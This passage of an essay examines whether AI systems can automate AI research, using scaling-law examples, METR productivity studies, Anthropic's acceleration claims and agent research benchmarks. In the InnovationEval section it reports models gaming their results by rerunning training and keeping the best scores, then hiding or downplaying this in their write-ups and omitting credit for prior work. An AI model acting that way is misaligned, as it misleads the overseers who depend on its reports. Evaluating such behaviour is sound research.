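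The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption can fail in AI research, because a team that has used its year's compute on a failed run can't get back to where it was. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, allows agents that act partly at random, and extends the result to less capable agents. Agents that pursue only immediate results remain an exception, since their choices need not reveal any world model, as Richens and colleagues proved.

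This doesn't prove that any existing language model is general enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense, meaning that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, whether or not the agent consults it when planning. Still, the theorem makes it hard to accept LeCun's statement to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Agents that finish week-long software tasks, even half the time, probably have a decent model of software. By the same reasoning, an agent that reliably pursues long research goals must have a decent model of how experiments turn out.

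### The case that AI research is different

LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics. He told Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, that language models work so well there because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" in those fields. Much of AI research is programming. The research uses code, data and measurements, which a language model can read, and its experiments run on computers that an agent can operate without handling physical objects.

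An agent also doesn't need to predict a result it can get by experiment. If it isn't sure that a change to a program will work, it can run the program. When an experiment costs $20, it can afford to test nearly everything it is unsure about. LeCun similarly recommends that a system recognise when its prediction is unreliable, take the action, and correct its model if the result is a surprise. He calls this a form of curiosity, like that of babies who drop toys from a high chair to check that everything falls.

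However, LeCun's exception is narrower than it looks. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton pointed out that in Go or formal mathematics a system already knows what each move does, so it can plan without first learning a model. He said he knew of no system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he suspected someone would find a counterexample. Javed limited that claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered itself.

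Training a neural network differs from Go in this respect. The code specifies every step, but nobody can tell from reading it how capable the resulting network will be. Researchers have to study training much as they would the weather, by measuring it and looking for regularities. Before a three-month training run, they have to predict the result from smaller runs.

### When a small run points the wrong way

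Suppose a team is choosing between training methods A and B. Let C be the compute in a run, measured in multiples of a small test run. The part of the error that training can remove is 0.97 × C^(−0.045) for A and 1.00 × C^(−0.050) for B. A has the lower error in the test run, but B improves slightly faster with scale.

| Compute | Error with A | Error with B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 1.000 | A, by 3.0% |
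| 10 | 0.875 | 0.891 | A, by 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.788 | 0.794 | A, by 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.641 | 0.631 | B, by 1.5% |

B overtakes A at about 440 units. A team that ran only the first test would choose A. In the full-sized run, A would need 41% more compute to match B, which would add $41 million to a $100 million run. If the team ran the first three tests and noticed A's lead shrinking, it could predict the reversal. This is harder in practice because two runs of the same method also differ by chance, so a lead of 0.7% may be noise.

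Something similar happened with optimizers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes in its weights. AdamW has been the standard for years. Developers of newer optimizers, such as Muon, reported training models up to twice as fast as with AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned eleven optimizers and compared them at several model sizes. Muon was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

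They also found that many of the original comparisons had been unfair. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made a standard training recipe up to twice as fast. The optimizers' ranking could also change during a run, so a team that stopped early to save money might choose the worse one.

But the predicted reversal may have been wrong. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that Muon's lead shrank because researchers had chosen poor settings for the larger models. They derived how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider and combined this with a rule for weight decay. With these rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but with the wrong rules its lead quickly disappeared.

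So the same method can do better or worse than its rival at scale, depending on whether the researcher knows how to scale it. Fitting a curve to small runs would not have revealed this. The researchers needed an idea about why the curve bent, and Vafa's network had no such idea about orbits. Neither group tested models near frontier size. Kimi K2's developers trained a model with a trillion weights using a version of Muon, but their success doesn't show that AdamW would have done worse, and hardly anyone can afford to train a second model of that size for comparison.

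Small runs are a better guide in some areas than in others. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text to see how well small models predict which text is best for larger ones. Results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two collections was better for models with 1 billion weights about 80% of the time, using about 1/44 of the compute. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes did no better for the same compute. Accuracy depended heavily on the skill being tested. Small runs predicted scores on an easy science test well, but on one reading test they were almost useless until they used nearly as much compute as the large runs.

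If a team made ten such choices independently, it would have an 11% chance of getting them all right (0.8¹⁰). Most of the mistakes would probably be between collections that are almost equally good, so they would do little harm. But the step from 150 million to 1 billion weights is tiny compared with the step from an affordable experiment to a frontier model.

### Machines and people

Some of the work that supports AI research is physical, such as making chips and keeping data centres powered and cooled. This work is close to the industrial control that LeCun wants AMI's models to do, and his argument about physical world models applies to it directly. A company could leave these jobs to people and still automate the research, but it could then expand its computing power only as fast as people could build chips and data centres.

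Hardware also influences a team's research results. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, far ahead of the rest. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with their own ranking to batch size, the amount of text a network processes before each update. They used 128 chips, which work efficiently only with large batches, while the other group appears to have used mainly one to eight. An agent that read both papers without considering the hardware would think they contradict each other.

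People are harder to predict than machines. Users decide whether a new model is any good, and they may dislike one that does well on every test. Colleagues have tacit knowledge that is not recorded in any log. Sutton told his hosts at Sequoia that what mattered to him at that moment was what they were thinking, and that he could not learn this from any synthetic data. Language models may be less handicapped at predicting people than at predicting how a pen falls, because they are trained on a vast amount of text in which people say what they want. A company can also run a trial with real users, though that takes days or weeks rather than minutes.

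### Is a computing cluster a big world?

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis holds that the world is more complex than any agent, so they would expect any fixed model of AI research to fail. Sutton considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal version in which the agent is a computation inside its environment, and so is always smaller than that environment.

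Taken literally, the hypothesis holds even for a cluster, which is a closed set of machines that people designed and in which every bit can be inspected. An agent that works on AI research may be running on the cluster it studies, alongside thousands of copies of itself and a new network about as large as it is. The agent can't hold the full state of that network in its activations, let alone everything that will happen to the network over three months. In general, it also can't learn the exact result of a run with less computation than the run itself takes.

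The size of the world matters less than Sutton and Javed suggest, because researchers rarely need to know the exact state of what they study. LeCun's favourite example is the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignores the position of every molecule. Similarly, a scaling law predicts the result of a training run and ignores the individual weights. The size of the world matters little where researchers have found such a summary, but they have none for a model's abilities or for how users will react to it.

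The other half of the hypothesis, that the agent has to keep updating its approximations, is more of a problem. The rules for scaling AdamW are wrong for Muon, so agents that invent new methods would keep running into Forethought's "paradigm tax".

Javed says that agents should learn from simulators, as long as they build the simulators themselves and correct them when they are wrong. AI research already has something like this, since every small training run simulates a large one, and an agent can run as many as its budget allows. But results from small runs may not hold in large ones, just as a robot trained in simulation may fail in a real kitchen.

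AI research therefore needs a world model in LeCun's sense, one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Here the state is a training recipe with the results so far, and the action is a change to the recipe or its scale. The prediction should include a measure of confidence, so that the system can decide when to run another test. Such a model needs the kind of abstraction LeCun describes, but it doesn't obviously need video or JEPA, because the observations are already text and numbers.

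### Can language models predict experiments?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested part of this ability by giving models descriptions of two research ideas and asking which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even with a tool that looked up related papers. A system built for the task reached 63.6% accuracy in a test of how well its skill generalised. This suggests that the published record contains useful clues that the standard models weren't using. Both standard models are now well over a year old, and their successors may do much better without special training.

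*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides far more material for such training, with 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. The researchers used these pairs to train models with only 8 billion weights. But leaderboards mostly list ideas that worked well enough for someone to publish, while a company's own records contain many that failed.

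A forecast that is right 64% of the time is less reliable than DataDecide's small runs, which were right 80% of the time, but it can still be useful alongside them. Suppose both figures applied to the same decision and their errors were independent. If the forecast agreed with the small run, the chance that both were right would rise to about 87%. If they disagreed, the chance that the small run was right would fall to about 70%. The team would still follow the small run in either case, but it could use the disagreements to choose which experiments to repeat at a larger size before committing to a full run.

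Neither forecasting test covered the most important prediction, which is whether a method that won in a small run will also win in a large one. An AI company could test this with its own records. It would give a model only the small runs from before a past decision, then ask which recipe won at full scale and how sure the model is. The model's training data would have to end before the decision. Few companies have done enough full-scale runs for a reliable score, so most of the questions would have to be about medium-sized runs.

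## Which parts of AI research depend on skill learned on the job?

Researchers who can predict how a large training run will turn out mostly learned that skill at work, by watching earlier runs succeed or fail. They also learned which machines in the cluster break down and whom to ask about old code. Models don't learn this way. How much that matters depends on how much of the job people can learn only by doing it, and on whether a company could give a model the same knowledge by other means.

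### The stages of a project

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They described a cycle of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, with a lot of reading and talking to colleagues. One cycle can contain another, as when a researcher testing a new architecture hits a strange bug and has to form a hypothesis about it and run a small experiment.

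The interviewees' forecasts are already out of date. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on tasks such as coding and debugging, and six expected mostly better assistants. Only two expected that by 2029 agents would be able to take a plain-language description, write the code and run the experiment, but agents were doing much of that by 2026.

The division of the work has held up better. Epoch AI's 2026 list of more than sixty tasks follows a similar cycle but covers operations in much more detail. Only two of the eight interviewees had described operations as a separate kind of work. The list has separate tasks for monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware, and keeping released models available to users. It also divides decisions that call for taste into separate tasks, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

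The table below regroups this work into seven stages. The feedback times are rough and partly follow Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher (he studies what happens inside models) who advises newcomers to the field. Nanda sorts research skills by how soon feedback arrives: minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for setting priorities, and months for coming up with good ideas.

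| Stage | What a newcomer lacks after reading all the documents | How people acquire it | Time to feedback | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | A sense of which ideas will pay off | Seeing projects succeed and fail, working with a mentor | Months to years | Only rough rules |
| Designing experiments | Knowing which result would settle the question | Running weak experiments and hearing criticism | Days to weeks | Partly |
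| Writing code | The reasons for odd parts of the codebase | Making changes that colleagues review | Minutes to days | Mostly, but people often don't |
| Running and debugging large jobs | The cluster's usual faults, and practice at tracing new ones | Watching over runs | Minutes to days, longer for silent faults | The faults yes, the skill partly |
| Reading results | Knowing when to suspect a bug | Tracing surprising results to their cause | Hours to weeks | Partly |
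| Deciding what to do next | Knowing when to persist and when to give up | Seeing where earlier choices led | Weeks to months | Only rough rules |
| Coordinating with others | Who knows what, and whose judgment to trust | Working with those people | Days to months | The facts yes, the trust hardly |

One of Owen's interviewees said that much of the job would never appear in a research paper, because it consisted of dealing with problems in large computing clusters. Another described having to work out how an accelerator chip was designed in order to write fast code for it. Six of the eight stressed that planning was extremely important, although it took little of their time, far less than engineering and debugging.

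That balance shifts as agents take over the engineering. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output there, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Suppose that implementing and running experiments takes 60% of a researcher's time, as one interviewee estimated, and that agents make it eight times faster. The same project would then take 47.5% as long, and the share of the researcher's time spent on everything else would rise from 40% to 84%. The stages that depend most on judgment, which were a small part of the work in 2024, could soon make up most of it.

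### Local facts, craft and taste

Learning on the job covers three kinds of knowledge. Local facts, such as a codebase's quirks or a cluster's faults, are specific to one company. General craft, such as finding out why a training run went wrong, would be just as useful at a competitor. Research taste is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

Suppose the error in a large training run suddenly jumps. A local fact may explain it, such as that one rack of machines has corrupted data before. An engineer with craft knows to go back to a copy of the model saved before the jump and continue without that rack. If the jump happens again, someone needs taste to judge whether it is a nuisance to work around or a sign that the method is flawed.

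A model's notes and context window are good places to keep local facts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, points out that newly hired junior software engineers often need weeks before they contribute anything of economic value. What a person hears and reads in those weeks would fit into a long context window. A large codebase would not fit, but a model can search it. Notes are also easy to update when local facts change. When someone repairs a faulty rack, an agent can delete the line about it, whereas a fact in the weights would stay there until the next round of training.

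A model can learn practical research skills before it starts the job. One of Owen's interviewees said that when a system fails to load a saved model, an engineer first tries a single machine without parallel computing, perhaps with an architecture known to work, then adds one complication at a time. This method would work at any company. A developer could create as much practice as it wanted by deliberately breaking small training runs and rewarding the model for finding the fault. The developer could grade the answers automatically because it would know what it had broken.

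Such training would be harder for faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together, because staging them is expensive. Another interviewee said that the worst bugs produce mathematically wrong results with no error message. A developer can plant silent bugs too, but only kinds that somebody has already thought of.

Taste differs from local facts and craft because neither a document nor a quick exercise teaches much of it. Researchers rely on taste most when choosing a problem and deciding what to do next, while writing code depends mainly on local facts and craft.

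### What it costs to be new to a project

METR's time-horizon paper includes a small test that helps separate knowledge of a particular codebase from general skill. METR took several real issues from one of its own code repositories and timed the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Three issues took the maintainers five minutes each and the contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Another took the maintainers 20 minutes and the contractors 113.

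The differences in completion time are more informative than the ratios, which make the newcomers look hopelessly slow. On all four jobs, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the codebase than like being slower at everything. If the extra time were always an hour and a half, it would hardly matter on a task that takes a week. But larger tasks involve more of the codebase, so the extra time must grow to some extent, and four jobs are far too few to show how fast. The contractor's solution to the 20-minute job also still needed changes before METR could use it.

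METR gave the same issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. One issue, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, required simple comments in ten files, and the models failed to complete it in 30 attempts. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase, whereas contractors often didn't know the tools. One contractor had to ask what DVC was (a program for managing data and experiments). So even these models, which are far behind current ones, had more general knowledge than the contractors and mostly lacked knowledge specific to the codebase.

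METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a capable newcomer a working day. Someone who had worked on the project for years would probably finish it sooner, perhaps much sooner.

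### The developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools with developers who knew their projects well. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

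The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for nearly every task, whether the developer could use AI tools. These were mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

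The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance, and the researchers used the developers' own forecasts to correct for this.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their code and how much they relied on undocumented knowledge. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and didn't choose the right place to make edits. Another explained that the model lacked information about the data the program would handle, so it couldn't identify a line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The developer had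 this knowledge, but it was very hard to give to the model as context.

AI helped more when the developers were unfamiliar with the work. One had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes) and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another developer's tool found a function for running tests that the developer hadn't known was in their own project. We would expect this pattern from a system that has general programming skill but knows little about the specific project. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because these comparisons divide an already small study into smaller groups. The tools were also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

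METR repeated the study from August 2025 with newer tools, 47 new developers and ten of the original ones. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New group, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers now worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they had difficulty saying how long a task had taken.

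The developers who returned presumably knew their projects at least as well as before. If their improvement is real, better models and tools, and perhaps more practice with them, made up for much of the context the models lacked, even though the models' weights still didn't change during a project. So while the original result is good evidence that context matters, it does little to show that a model has to learn on the job to become useful to people who already have that context.

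### How researchers acquire taste

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems, and says it is hard to work on deliberately. Nanda uses the term for any open-ended decision in a project, such as judging whether an odd result is an important clue or a distraction. He thinks talent plays a part, but that people learn taste mostly from experience.

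Nanda compares this to training a neural network that starts out badly and gets very little data. Someone who finishes two projects a year sees 20 outcomes in a decade, and some of those will have depended more on luck or careful work than on the choice of project. He advises getting more data and learning more from each piece. A student can predict a mentor's answer before asking a question and, if the prediction is wrong, keep restating the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with the summary. Three such questions a week for 50 weeks would let the student check 150 predictions. Nanda also recommends predicting a paper's results before reading them, and writing down predictions about one's own experiments to review later.

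An agent can already log its predictions and check them, but improving its intuition from the results is harder. A student who has misjudged ten similar experiments starts to feel uneasy about the eleventh, while an agent has only a note about the first ten and has to recognise that the note is relevant.

Developers could also train taste in advance, with experienced researchers as mentors. Anthropic's comparison of its models' suggested next steps with its researchers' own, described earlier, could supply data for this. The models seldom improved on the researchers' strong steps, so they still had plenty to learn from those steps. But a model trained to agree with experienced researchers would also pick up their mistakes, which only the outcomes of projects could correct.

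Researchers get feedback on some parts of taste much sooner than on others. They often find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, or whether a guess about a strange graph was right. Nanda expects people to improve at these skills well before they become good at choosing problems. Reinforcement learning could probably train a model in them too, since the model can make many attempts. Decisions that take months to prove right or wrong provide far fewer results to train on.

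Nanda also warns that taste often transfers poorly from other fields. This would be a problem for fast-moving automated research, because taste trained on last year's methods might not suit this year's. Human researchers face the same problem, but they adjust a little after every project.

### Learning from everyone else's experience

The best counterargument is that AI companies record much of what their researchers do. They have every code change, reviewers' comments, the settings and results of experiments, and long chat discussions, and they can also transcribe meetings. A model trained on these records would learn from the whole company's work, of which any one researcher sees only a small part.

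A company with 1,000 researchers who each finish two projects a year would accumulate 2,000 outcomes a year, 100 times the 20 that one researcher sees in a decade. Even a model that needed 100 times as many examples as a person could therefore learn a decade's worth of research taste from one year of records, if the records contained what people learn from. Regular retraining would keep the model reasonably up to date.

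Records often leave out why people did things. Owen's interviewees described papers and documentation as something of an afterthought, and most of their communication was informal. A code repository would show that the line in the compatibility example had been there for years, but perhaps not the reason for it. People also rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. A company could have agents ask the researchers about these gaps, and this would probably recover many local facts. It would help less with taste, because an experienced researcher who distrusts a result may be unable to say why.

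Watching people work has similar limits. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, noting when a developer was writing code, reading, or checking the AI's output. When the screen showed no activity, they could only label the time as idle or miscellaneous, whether the developer was taking a break or working out what was wrong with the whole approach. Recordings of experts also contain few of the mistakes a beginner would make, so a model trained on them gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

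The most serious gap in the records is the lack of results for ideas that nobody tried. If a team considers ten ideas and tests two, the records show how those two turned out but nothing about the other eight. A model trained on them could learn which ideas the company tends to favour, but not whether it was right to reject the rest. The company could cheaply test a random sample of rejected ideas in small experiments and learn a lot about its own judgment. It couldn't do the same with full-sized training runs, where taste matters most and there are only a few outcomes to learn from each year.

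As agents do more of the research, the records will improve in some ways, because an agent can save its commands and written reasoning as it works. However, two of Owen's interviewees worried about handing over the implementation. One said that writing the code for a new idea, and seeing all the decisions it involves, helps a researcher understand the idea and later work out what went wrong. If an agent makes those decisions instead, the researcher doesn't learn from them, and the agent may keep only what it puts in its notes.

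## How much AI research have current systems automated?

Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. But when outsiders have given agents an open research problem to work on alone, the agents have nearly always failed.

### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. Claude also contributes to the other 74%, because a researcher can lead a task and still have Claude write all the code for it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic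 merged into its production software.

The share has been rising, and Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first 26%. Companies normally hand over the easiest tasks first, so the trend could slow well before 100%.

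OpenAI says its "research intern" can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As a more specific example, it said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI left this contribution out of its 81-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Without details, outsiders can't tell whether the model made any important decisions or mainly ran a procedure that people had designed.

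These reports describe who does the work, not how fast the models improve. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the speed of improvement, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI's work on research rather than faster growth in compute. In early November the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

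### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can compare that statement with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

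Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
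| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not in assumptions such as how difficulty varies across tasks. METR thought most of the alternatives in the third row fitted the data about equally well. It gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look bigger.

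METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. The estimate doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. The second account fits the earlier argument that running many trials can make up for inefficient learning when each trial takes little effort.

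Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors speed up. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and some forecasts, so readers can't check much of METR's case themselves. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work.

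METR's estimate of the pace, even if correct, applies to tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link to broader ability is uncertain. It also says AI can't yet independently make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life" there. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

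The assessment also shows that conclusions depend heavily on which evidence a reader can see. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

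### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Let *f* be the share of past progress that came from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, methods have to improve

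1 + 1/*f*

times as fast as before. This is 2.5 times if *f* is two-thirds and 3 times if *f* is one-half, which matches Cotra's estimate.

Developing better methods requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour when compute stays the same. Labour must then increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Because she is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

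The result is close to the estimate from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal Slack polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised another staff survey for its small sample and its framing. The open-source developers in METR's 2025 study also believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

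Cotra's calculation is sensitive to her assumption about labour. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods would need 3.7 times as much labour, not 6.25. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of researchers' work. Claude leads only 26% of the research, so it would also have to do most of the work on tasks that people lead. That is possible, since writing code and running experiments used to take up so much of the job. Still, a figure of 4 would be easier to reconcile with Anthropic's own number than a figure of 12.

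### Can an agent rediscover a published method?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can do a whole research project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with SDPO, the method described earlier in which a model learns from its own corrected attempts. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training.

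Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, that figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, which can make a useless method look effective. For scale, SDPO beat an improved version of GRPO by 7.6 percentage points in the programming experiment described earlier, and 15% of a lead that size is 1.1 points. If identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average, so luck alone could produce a bigger apparent improvement than Sol's method did.

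The models' reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. Both models also barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. A company using such results would need people to check each one, which would limit how much time the agents saved.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several experiments had negative results. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published result, although the hard part of the discovery was already done.

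A published paper is a demanding standard, because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. Many competent teams could use 3,000 GPU-hours on a new training method and find little worth publishing. The result for Fable 5 may also understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with the model. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which is why they left it out of their main experiments.

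### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

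Reviewers gave one of the agents' papers a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' initial ones. But the agents tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results looked poor, and wrote up weak negative findings as if they were conclusive.

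The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, argued that no such detector could exist, and never changed direction in the 110 hours it had left. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, as instructed, and the reviewers raised most of the objections the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but didn't start over.

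A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in much the same way. Sol did find a realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen method properly.

Unlike InnovationEval, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents started with ambitious claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The difference may be that InnovationEval gave its agents a score to beat, while these agents wrote for a reviewer. But the two projects also tested mostly different models, so the cause is unclear.

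Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check their interpretation. The experts' criticisms are specific enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, but it could have influenced which failures the team emphasised.

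### ResearchGym and the AI Scientist

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used smaller problems and more attempts. Each of its five problems gives an agent the code of a prize-winning or highlighted 2025 conference paper, with the paper's new method removed. The agent has to beat the older methods that remain. A GPT-5-based agent tried each problem three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

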